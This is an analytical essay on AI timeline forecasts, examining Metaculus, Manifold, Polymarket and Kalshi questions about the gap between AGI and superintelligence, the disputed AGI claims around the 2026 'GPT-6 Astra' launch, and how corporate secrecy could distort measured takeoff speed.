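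The oracle forecasts are a check on the others. An AI that can do any task should also be able to answer questions, so an oracle should normally arrive first or at the same time. The medians are consistent with this, and Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* had a median forecast of 77% from 149 people in autumn 2024. The upper quartiles don't fit as well. In late October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the oracle would take longer than 159 months and a 25% chance that superintelligent AI would take longer than 135 months. If every superintelligent AI could serve as an oracle, the upper quartile for the oracle should be no larger than the one for superintelligent AI. Only 240 people had forecast the oracle question, compared with 332 for the other, so a few people who expected a long wait for an oracle could have caused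 this.

The forecasts in Metaculus's "Five years after AGI" series are hard to reconcile with a short gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. The 2026 curve gives superintelligent AI a little over a 60% chance of arriving within five years of weak AGI. Yet the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41% a year, roughly double the usual rate, and the forecast for the share of the US population in work was 39.7%. That would be a large fall in employment, but tens of millions of Americans would still be working alongside machines that could probably do any job as well as the best person. Perhaps forecasters expect laws, customs or slow construction to limit the use of these machines. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the employment question, so they may simply disagree with the forecasters behind the 2026 curve.

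The median date for weak AGI, where the clock starts, has been surprisingly stable. In late October 2025, forecasters gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by April 9, 2026. It had not been announced by then. With no other news, ruling out the dates that had passed would have moved the median to about 2029. Instead, the median moved a few weeks earlier, to September 3, 2027, so progress in AI must have roughly offset the wait. In summer 2026, forecasters again gave a 25% chance of an announcement within months, this time by September 23, 2026. Without an announcement by then, anyone who held that view should have moved their median to sometime in 2028, unless models such as GPT-6 Astra had changed their mind about the tests.

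### Superintelligence before general AI?

Metaculus also asks when the first "general AI" will arrive, using harder criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can use text, images and audio, and try to expose the machine with difficult questions. It must also have general robotic abilities, which it can demonstrate by assembling a model car from instructions. The other two tests are MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

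In the summer of 2026, the median date for general AI was November 8, 2030, about 38 months after the median for weak AGI. Superintelligent AI was forecast to follow weak AGI by only 28 months, which would put it in January 2030, ten months before general AI. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an AI that can match the best people at any task could pass every test on the general AI list.

The mismatch used to be larger. A commenter in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* was puzzled that Metaculus put general AI 11 years after weak AGI but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice before. In late October 2025, the medians for weak AGI and general AI were still about 68 months apart, roughly twice the forecast gap to superintelligence.

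The medians alone do not show that the forecasts contradict each other, because the two median dates can come from different possible futures. The table below shows four futures that a hypothetical forecaster considers equally likely.

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligent AI | Weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | August 2026 | December 2026 | February 2027 | 6 months |
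| Fast | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 | 24 months |
| Slow | June 2028 | June 2031 | June 2033 | 60 months |
| Very slow | June 2032 | June 2038 | June 2047 | 180 months |

General AI comes before superintelligence in every row. The four futures also match all nine quartiles and medians that Metaculus displayed for the three questions in summer 2026. For example, two of the four have weak AGI before the median date of September 3, 2027, two have general AI before the median date of November 8, 2030, and two have a gap from weak AGI to superintelligence shorter than the median of 28.1 months. Subtracting the median dates gives 38 months between weak AGI and general AI, but in two of the four futures general AI follows weak AGI within a year.

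The numbers still limit what a consistent forecaster can believe. If general AI can't come later than superintelligence, anyone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within 28.1 months of weak AGI must see at least a 50% chance of general AI in that time, which seems reasonable. The older figures required at least a 50% chance of general AI within ten months of weak AGI, but the same people also saw an even chance that it would not exist until 2038 or later. Someone could believe both, but it would be odd to think that AI will either pass the harder checklist almost immediately or probably do so very late.

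Few real forecasters are likely to have worked out a joint view of this kind. About 1,800 people had forecast weak AGI and 1,900 general AI, but only 357 had forecast the gap. The date for general AI has also moved a lot on its own. Longterm Wiki records a median of mid-2030 from early 2025. The median was June 2033 by October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026, and November 2030 by that summer. Between October and the summer, the date moved 31 months earlier, while the forecast gap to superintelligence fell by less than five months. Forecasters seem to treat the date and the gap as separate topics, which would explain why the mismatch shrinks and grows with the general AI date.

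Under the written definitions, superintelligent AI must handle physical tasks such as professional sport, so it needs robotics at least as much as general AI does. Because software has improved faster than robots, the robotics test could explain the late date, but only if forecasters ignore those physical tasks and picture superintelligence as highly intelligent software in a data center.

A better reason for general AI to come late is that it has to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while superintelligent AI need only be created. A superintelligence could exist for some time before anyone publicly tested whether it could build a model car. This might explain a delay of several months, or longer if the developer kept the system secret, but it is unlikely to explain the differences of several years in the older forecasts.

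### Does anyone forecast the checklist?

Critics of the weak AGI question argue that its tests do not measure generality. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, the commenter fergusq wrote that a system that was clearly not a general intelligence could meet every condition. A developer could train an existing language model specifically on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and one Atari game. The model would seem unified because it was a single neural network, but it might be no better than before at anything else. If a publicity stunt like this started the clock, the gap to superintelligence could be very long.

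Defenders reply that four tests this different are hard to pass with a narrow system, and that the "unified" condition is there to rule out tricks. They also point out that no developer seems to have tried it. Some forecasters think Montezuma's Revenge is the most valuable test because it requires the system to learn something new in a limited time. The argument about the "unified" condition is weak, since the wording rules out separate subsystems but not special training. The point that nobody has tried is stronger, though it also shows that developers have little to gain by passing.

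By 2026 the checklist had become at least as likely to fail a general system as to pass a narrow one. Models that get perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and master unfamiliar games are general by most ordinary standards, but they may fail the checklist because their training data includes SAT questions.

The harder checklist has critics too. In its summary of the early 2025 forecasts, Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass the checklist's benchmarks and still not work independently enough to replace people. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Very little play money had changed hands, so the figure is closer to a straw poll than a market price.

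Some critics also complain that forecasters answer the question's title and skip its criteria. Others reply that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its apparent meaning. The "key factors" that users had added to the weak AGI question as of October 2025 give the complaint some support. They included a war over Taiwan, export controls on computer memory, contracts for computing power and the ability of AI agents to complete chains of more than 50 steps. None mentioned the Loebner Prize, the SAT or Montezuma's Revenge, which are all in the criteria. However, few people vote on these factors, and someone who had studied the criteria might feel no need to add one.

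As with HLMI and FAOL in the surveys, people who expect the same future can report different gaps because they interpret weak AGI differently. Two forecasters might both expect superintelligence in December 2030. The one who reads the checklist literally and dates weak AGI to December 2026 would answer 48 months, while the one who imagines a system that can hold down an office job and dates weak AGI to December 2028 would answer 24. A median of 28 months could come from a crowd that mostly imagines the office worker, or from one that reads the checklist literally and expects faster progress.

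### Scores that may arrive in 2200

Forecasters may have to wait until 2200 for their scores on casens's question, unless both events happen sooner. The incentive is lopsided because forecasters who are right about a long gap are less likely to live to see their scores than those who are right about a short one.

A simple case shows the effect. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the gap will be two years and a 50% chance that it will be sixty. She reports a probability q for the short gap and receives a logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses, so her expected score is

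0.5 ln q + 0.5 ln(1 − q).

This is highest at q = 0.5, her honest answer. But if she cares only about points she will live to see, the second term disappears. The remaining term, 0.5 ln q, is highest at q = 1, so she would do best to report that a short gap is certain.

Other incentives push the opposite way. A commenter on Grilo's bet pointed out that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be a disaster, in which case winning is worth little. Points on a forecasting site would be worth even less than money. Grilo replied to the commenter with an example in which the person betting on superintelligence has a 60% chance of winning, has only an 80% chance of being paid after a win, and always pays after a loss. The expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake. A later deadline could therefore make the bet attractive to some of these people, but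 not to someone who is almost sure that nobody will be around to pay.

Metaculus also lists a "spot scoring time" for each question, which is when a forecast counts towards one type of score. For casens's question it was December 31, 2021, a day after opening, and for Anthony's it was January 20, 2020, two days after opening. A spot score for either question would not reflect anything forecasters have learned since. Most people who update these forecasts today probably do so out of interest or for their reputation. Those motives may keep them honest, but give them little reason to spend hours checking one curve against another.

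One alternative is to score forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for questions about the distant future. (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament's results with Metaculus.) Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters their results within months and a reason to think about what careful people would conclude. But it rewards them for predicting opinion, so an error that both groups share would not lower their scores.

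Without scores, people disagree about whether to take the forecasts seriously. In the discussion about short timelines, one participant argued that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, particularly for an event with no precedent. Another replied that careful analysis can still help, and recalled people in late 2018 and early 2019 who were already asking whether text prediction might lead to general intelligence. Those examples show that some individuals anticipated the direction of AI research, but they aren't evidence that the median forecast of 357 volunteers can distinguish a gap of two years from one of ten.

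## The AGI claims of 2026 and the markets that wait for a declaration

Some forecasting questions start the clock when someone says AGI has arrived, rather than when an AI meets a checklist like the one on Metaculus. Some markets resolve when an AI company announces AGI, others resolve by vote, and one forecasting tournament asked what a single philosopher would say. In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, but it is hard to tell whether their statements satisfy any of these rules.

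### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI twice in 2026. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On September 6 he wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang first posted that the model had trained on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted the post and gave the number as 100,000. A takeoff clock that started with the March declaration would have run for almost six months before one that started with the September declaration.

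Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded when the company launched Astra on September 3. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

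Brockman had already gone a little further in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes him from that interview as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The society, which runs a long-standing series of AGI conferences, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test.

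Brockman's colleagues disagreed with him about the date. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports their views. About a week before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

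### The case for 2023 and the objections to 2026

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. Musser sets out the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, able to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

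This is a reasonable use of the word "general", but it makes a poor starting event for a takeoff question. The idea of an intelligence explosion depends on AI good enough at research to build better AI. A system that could attempt anything but did most of it badly would not start that process.

Other researchers told Musser that even current systems fall short. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than these models do and would not need vast computing power for a simple query. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field of AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster. He also says it lacks a creative spark.

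Bach's objection matters more for the word "AGI" than for the surveys, which define HLMI by what machines can do and at what price, however they learned it. Goertzel's remark about speed is an odd complaint about human-level AI, since doing a skilled person's work faster is close to what most definitions require. The missing creative spark is more serious, because an AI that never had a new research idea would speed up science much less than one that did.

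Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang with a test he had designed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and the two had said beforehand that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Setting a standard in advance makes it harder to change later, but other people still have to accept it.

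The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it assessed Astra against a range of proposals, from Turing's Imitation Game to Nilsson's Employment Test. Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Imitation Game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalized and verified it.

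The Huxiu essay argues that the size of the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving undercuts this argument by pointing out that a vague target can look clear from a distance and still become disputed as it gets closer. If AI meets one definition of AGI in 2023, another in 2026 and a third in 2031, then in 1990 all three are more than thirty years away, and choosing between them hardly matters. In September 2026, one is three years past, one is happening now and one is five years off.

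If Irving is right, people should expect a loud dispute when AI is near the target, and they can't tell from the dispute whether AI has reached it. The definition would also matter most just when a takeoff question starts to apply. The eight years spanned by those three dates are more than three times the 28 months that Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and superintelligence.

### Waiting for a company to announce it

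Polymarket, where people bet money on events, has a question on whether OpenAI will announce by December 31, 2026 that it "has created an artificial general intelligence". The announcement can come from OpenAI or an official representative. Polymarket will settle the bet mainly on information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

Kalshi, a US exchange for bets of this kind, has a stricter rule for its market on whether any company will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must "explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The rule for Kalshi's market on OpenAI alone is much vaguer. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, that market resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces that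 "they have attained AGI", with the outcome "verified from OpenAI".

Huang's post should not count under any of these rules. He runs Nvidia, and he was announcing that a different company had achieved AGI.

Brockman's words are harder to judge. As president of OpenAI, speaking at its own press briefing, he was surely an official representative under Polymarket's rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, understood him to mean that Astra qualifies as AGI. But he offered a personal belief, left users to judge, and did not say yes when asked if the declaration was formal. Fried reported those qualifications, so credible reporters gave different accounts of the event. The case for Yes is weaker under Kalshi's stricter rule, because "Welcome to the AGI era" does not explicitly state that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

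ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the Polymarket question as having several sources and no rule for breaking a tie between them. Polymarket settles the question through UMA, a system in which a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on disputes that aren't resolved earlier, so people with no connection to OpenAI could decide a question about what OpenAI said.

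All prediction markets have borderline cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* imagines a bet on whether Iran's supreme leader will be out of power, under a rule that covers being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and asks what happens if he gets stuck in an elevator and misses a meeting. A half-declaration of AGI is much more likely than such an accident, because an executive can get publicity from the word without having to defend it. A looser rule would count more such statements. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* accepted "statements from key executives", but still resolved to No in August 2025.

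The following prices predate the Astra launch, so they show how likely traders thought an announcement was, not how they judged Brockman's words.

| Announcement of AGI | Market | Date of price | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By OpenAI, before 2027 | Polymarket | June 2026 | 12% |
| By OpenAI, before 2027 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 15% |
| By OpenAI, before 2028 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 26% |
| By OpenAI, before 2030 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 44% |
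| By any company, before 2029 | Kalshi | June 2026 | 64% |
| By any company, before 2030 | Kalshi | June 2026 | 71% |
| By any company, before 2031 | Kalshi | June 2026 | 73% |

The figures for any company imply that if nobody has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the chance of an announcement during that year is 7 ÷ 36, or 19%. If there is still none by the start of 2030, the chance for that year falls to 2 ÷ 29, or 7%. AI will presumably be more capable in 2030 than in 2029, so the chance should rise if announcements depend on capability. Perhaps traders think that companies that haven't used the term "AGI" by then will have stopped caring about it. Or perhaps few people trade on the later dates because doing so would tie up their money for years.

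Even an accurate price for an announcement says little about AGI itself, because companies may announce it without having it or have it without announcing it:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement | no AGI)

Two invented traders, Ivo and Jana, would both pay 12 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if OpenAI makes the announcement.

| | AGI by the deadline | Announcement if AGI | Announcement if no AGI | Announcement | AGI, given an announcement |
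|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% | 67% |
| Jana | 5% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 21% |

Ivo thinks AGI is four times as likely as Jana does. If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI, he would probably believe it and she probably wouldn't. If a takeoff question started with the announcement, both would forecast from the same date, but only Ivo would expect the system to be capable of much.

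### Who gains from a declaration

Huang sells the chips that companies use to train their models, as TechSpot's headline notes, so he benefits if buyers think those chips have produced AGI. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it as one. Until April 2026, though, OpenAI's largest partner could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had declared AGI.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its total commitment later reached $13 billion. In return it received rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. Huxiu traces how the part of the agreement that dealt with AGI changed:

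| Date | Effect of AGI on the agreement |
|---|---|
| From 2019 | If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft lost its rights to later technology |
| 2023 | A second trigger: a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | No effect: Microsoft's license runs to 2032 and the revenue sharing to 2030, whatever OpenAI declares |

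The original clause was meant to stop one company from owning a technology that OpenAI had promised would benefit everyone, but the contract did not clearly define AGI. OpenAI's board had a reason to declare AGI early, since that would have freed the company from sharing its best models with Microsoft. It also had a strong reason to wait, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a premature declaration would have started a dispute between them. Microsoft had a strong reason to argue that AGI was still far away. The timing of a declaration in those years therefore depended partly on business negotiations, which forecasters had to take into account.

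The profit trigger replaced a judgement about intelligence with a financial test that accountants can check. But that test could track technical progress poorly, since a very capable system might earn little in a crowded market. The panel then removed the advantage of declaring AGI early, because OpenAI could no longer act on its own declaration alone.

Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to talk about AGI without putting the agreement at risk, and it has less need to be exact. To end Microsoft's rights, the board would have had to say formally that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which is what Kalshi's rule requires. OpenAI's president can say "AGI era" at a product launch without making a formal claim. The end of the clause may therefore have made loose claims more likely and formal ones less likely. Huxiu's essay does not infer a motive from the order of events, and Brockman may simply believe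 what he said.

Announcement markets have their own incentive problem because the people who decide whether to make the announcement could bet on it. Kalshi bars employees of the company concerned from betting, along with employees of the other sources it uses to settle the market and anyone else with important inside information. The Information has described companies scrambling to stop their staff from using confidential knowledge to bet.

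### Letting a majority decide

Manifold's six-month market depends on two monthly polls of the site's users, one on whether weak AGI exists and the other on whether weak superintelligence does. Neither poll defines its term, except to say that a weak system need not act in the physical world. The clock starts in the first month when more people vote yes than no on AGI. The market resolves to No if "seven or more months elapse" before most voters say yes on superintelligence. Otherwise it resolves to Yes, even if the majority for superintelligence comes before the one for AGI. When the market opened, the trend suggested a majority for AGI in February 2025, which would have set the deadline for superintelligence in August.

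A vote produces an answer without anyone having to organise a Turing test or decide what Brockman meant, but the first majority may come by chance. Suppose 45% of users believe that weak AGI exists, and a fresh random sample of 100 votes each month. There is about a 13% chance of more than 50 yes votes in any one month, and about a 58% chance of this happening at least once in six months. Real polls attract many of the same voters each time, which makes the result less erratic, but the rule still tends to start the clock early when opinion is close to even.

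The end event has the same weakness, and both polls also depend on how voters interpret the terms. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness. If Manifold's voters took AGI to mean superintelligence, they would not vote yes on AGI until they were nearly ready to vote yes on superintelligence. The two polls would then reach majorities close together, and the market would indicate a fast takeoff even if AI had improved slowly.

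In another market, Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, users vote at the start of each year on whether there was AGI in the year before. The creator wanted to leave the definition to "whatever future people think". Brockman has suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, but the market could miss that judgment because each poll covers only the previous year. If voters first say yes in January 2030, the market resolves to 2029, even if most of them have come to believe that AGI arrived in 2026. The market also depends on someone running the polls. One user noticed that the 2024 poll was due while the creator was away, and made one in case nobody else did.

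Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* relies instead on experts, who should be better informed than a poll of traders. A system counts as AGI if the "general consensus among experts" is that it meets their criteria, and superintelligence and disruptive change must then both follow within six months. Waiting for experts to agree would start the clock late, perhaps after superintelligence had made the argument pointless. Agüera y Arcas, Goertzel and Bach are all experts, and in September 2026 their dates for AGI were years apart. The market's prices are not much of a guide. In February 2026, with 20 traders, it gave a fast takeoff a 1.3% chance of having happened before 2025 and a 1.2% chance before 2026, even though the second period includes the first.

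### Letting one person decide

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked forecasters when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom, a philosopher, is the co-author of the 2012–13 survey and wrote a well-known book on superintelligence. Hadshar gives the median forecasts:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
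| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A single judge avoids the noise of a vote and has no product to sell. Forecasters can also read what Bostrom has written and work out roughly what would convince him. However, they are then predicting one man's opinion, and he might change his standard, lose interest or refuse to give a plain answer. He was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the forecasts for that year can hardly depend on his own verdict, unless forecasters expected people to live much longer by then. They may have used his name as shorthand for any careful, well-informed judge.

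The tournament also shows how much a forecast can depend on whether a judge or a written definition settles the question. In a survey after it ended, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. Those of them who had also forecast the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050. They apparently expected him to accept much less than the written definition required. Some of the difference may have other causes, because different numbers of people answered the two questions and only the tournament offered rewards for accuracy.

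If superintelligence is easier to recognise than AGI, a judge with a lower standard for AGI will start the clock earlier and report a slower takeoff than a more demanding judge. Having the same person judge both events would help only if they were equally demanding about each.

### Does Astra meet the definition from 2012?

Of the main surveys, Müller and Bostrom's has the definition of HLMI that is easiest to meet, so its clock should start first. Whether Astra meets it depends on how one reads "most professions" and "typical human". The typical human might be a typical member of the profession or a typical member of the public, who would do very badly as an accountant or a lawyer.

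| | Most professions on a list | The jobs that most people have |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a typical person | Arguably met, if the list has enough desk work | Not met, because too much of the work is physical |
| Compared with a typical worker in that job | Disputed | Not met |

People who argue for a yes can point to Astra's work in professional software. Fried describes OpenAI demonstrations in which it formatted a legal contract, and the company says it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access, reported that it did complex work by itself for days. Few people picked at random could do all of this, and many could do none of it.

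The argument for answering no concerns whole jobs rather than single tasks. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. A typical accountant does not get half of the long assignments wrong. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before OpenAI released Astra, so it is better evidence about AI agents in general than about this model. Software alone also fails on any reading that counts workers, because so many people do physical work such as farming, building, cooking, cleaning and caring for others.

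The definition is therefore met on its most generous reading but not on its strictest. This affects the forecast because the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. If the clock starts with Astra, those periods end in September 2028 and September 2056. But a respondent who imagined machines doing the jobs of most workers was not forecasting the two years after a system like Astra, and the survey did not record what each respondent imagined.

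### If the clock started in the past

Suppose HLMI arrived in 2023. Superintelligence had not followed by the end of 2025, so "within two years" is already false and the answer to that part of the question is 0%. The longer forecast changes too. The median answers in AI Impacts' latest surveys were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Someone who held both views and then saw two years pass without superintelligence should now put the thirty-year chance at

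(60% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) ≈ 56%.

The effect on a median gap can be much larger. Take a lognormal curve with a median of 28 months and a spread, σ, of 1.95, which is close to the Metaculus forecast of summer 2026. A forecaster with this view learns that the clock started 24 months ago and that the end event has not happened. She first needs the probability, on her original curve, of a gap longer than 24 months:

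P(G > 24) = 1 − Φ(ln(24 / 28) / 1.95) ≈ 0.53

All the shorter gaps are now impossible. Her new median is the length m that divides the remaining 0.53 in half, so P(G > m) must be about 0.266. The standard bell curve has that much probability above 0.626, which gives

m = 28 × e^(0.626 × 1.95) ≈ 95 months.

Of those 95 months, 24 have passed, so her median remaining wait is now about 71 months, or almost six years. She had expected to wait 28 months from the start of the clock.

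| Months since the clock started | Median remaining wait | Median total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months | 28 months |
| 6 | 42 months | 48 months |
| 12 | 53 months | 65 months |
| 24 | 71 months | 95 months |
| 36 | 87 months | 123 months |

This happens because the original curve covers gaps ranging from a few weeks to several decades. Two quiet years rule out the very fast takeoffs, leaving mostly slow ones. After 24 quiet months, a forecaster with the same median but a much narrower curve (σ = 0.5, with half the probability between 20 and 39 months) would expect to wait only another 12.

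The 71-month figure is also based only on the fact that superintelligence has not arrived. A real forecaster would also have watched AI's progress over those two years, and might reasonably expect a much shorter wait if it had been fast or a longer one if it had stalled. The calculation further assumes that someone would have noticed a superintelligence, which may be wrong if a laboratory kept it secret.

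More importantly, the forecaster may have learned nothing about AI. Suppose that in September 2026 she thinks weak AGI has just arrived and expects superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2029. A colleague then persuades her that "weak AGI" is an easier standard than she had realised and that a system met it in September 2024. Her beliefs about the technology haven't changed, so she should still expect superintelligence in January 2029. The gap between weak AGI and superintelligence grows from 28 to 52 months, but her remaining wait is still 28. The jump to 71 is right only if the kind of system she originally had in mind had already existed for two years.

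Most arguments about the AGI claims of 2026 are about what the term means. Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know roughly what the models of 2023 and 2026 can do, but they disagree about what to call them. If one of them won the argument, a forecaster would have no reason to change her expected date for superintelligence, because she would have learned nothing new about AI.

The forecaster may also be unsure which start date is right. If she gives equal weight to a clock that starts today and one that started 24 months ago, and applies the same curve to both, her median remaining wait is about 46 months. Forecasters who share that curve could give any answer from 28 to 71 months, depending only on the probability they assign to the earlier date.

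## When the first human-level system is kept secret

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still start the clock on the wrong day, because a company can build a system that meets the definition and tell nobody. In one Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many hours will pass between the first AGI coming online and the public learning of it. The answer will be based on "historical consensus" 50 years after the AGI becomes publicly known.

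In late October 2025, Metaculus displayed the forecast beside a related question, Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). The median forecast was that the secret would last 1,334 hours, or about 56 days, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 11 to 234 days. A lognormal curve through those quartiles gives about a one in five chance that the secret lasts more than a year. Only 65 people had answered, and they will not learn who was right for at least half a century.

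They may also have had different dates in mind. A system could "come online" when its main training run ends, when staff first use it, or when an experiment first shows what it can do. These events can be months apart.

### How secrecy distorts the gap

Let D₀ be the delay between the creation of the first AGI and the day the public learns of it, and let D₁ be the same delay for superintelligence. Anyone who works from the public dates will measure

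(T₁ + D₁) − (T₀ + D₀) = G + D₁ − D₀

instead of the true gap, G. Secrecy about AGI makes takeoff look faster than it was, and secrecy about superintelligence makes it look slower. If companies hide both for equally long, the errors cancel and the public dates give the right gap.

| True gap | AGI hidden for | Superintelligence hidden for | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 56 days | Not hidden | 26 months |
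| 12 months | 7 months | Not hidden | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 10 months | Not hidden | −6 months |

The first row combines the median Metaculus forecasts for the gap and the delay. An error of two months hardly matters there because forecasters disagree about the gap by years. In the second row, a takeoff that lasts a year appears to last five months when measured by public dates, so a bet on whether the gap is six months or less would pay the wrong side if it were settled by those dates.

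In the last row, the public hears about superintelligence six months before it learns that AGI had existed. This could happen if a company announced only its strongest system and news of the earlier one came out later. The negative number does not mean that superintelligence came first.

Secrecy causes the largest relative errors when takeoff is fast. In summer 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a one in four chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within 8.5 months. In the forecast for secrecy, a delay longer than 234 days (7.7 months) also had a one in four chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 16. In that case, if superintelligence were announced immediately, its public date would be less than a month after AGI's, or even before it. This is only a rough illustration because the two questions define AGI differently.

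Long delays would probably also tend to coincide with fast takeoffs. Buck and Anders argue in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that competition currently pushes companies to release models quickly. A company that pulled far ahead because its AI was speeding up its research would feel less of that pressure.

The same argument suggests that secrecy would grow during takeoff, which would make D₁ larger than D₀ and the measured gap too long. But a superintelligence might be hard to hide if its owner used it to design products or make money. Public dates could therefore make takeoff look either too fast or too slow.

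### Created, tested, announced or released

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the AGI claims of September 2026, went through several stages before customers could use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the company running training experiments on Astra-class models by July 20. Around the start of August, according to 潘's Chinese news report *OpenAI确认下一代模型Astra存在*, Altman demonstrated Astra to policymakers in Washington, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that it had produced ten new mathematical proofs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, a limited set of organizations got access first, and Fried reports that paying ChatGPT users were to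 follow "in the coming days".

If Astra were the first AGI, different questions would start the clock at different points in this history.

| Clock starts when the system is | Date for Astra | Questions that use this clock |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Unknown, with training under way by July 20 | The Metaculus gap question from casens; the expert surveys, which assume that HLMI exists |
| Devised, tested and publicly announced | September 3 at the earliest, if the launch counts as the announcement and someone has run the required tests | The Metaculus questions on the dates of weak AGI and general AI |
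| Released to customers | Soon after September 3 | A Manifold market on the release of AGI |
| Declared to be AGI | Disputed | The Polymarket and Kalshi markets |

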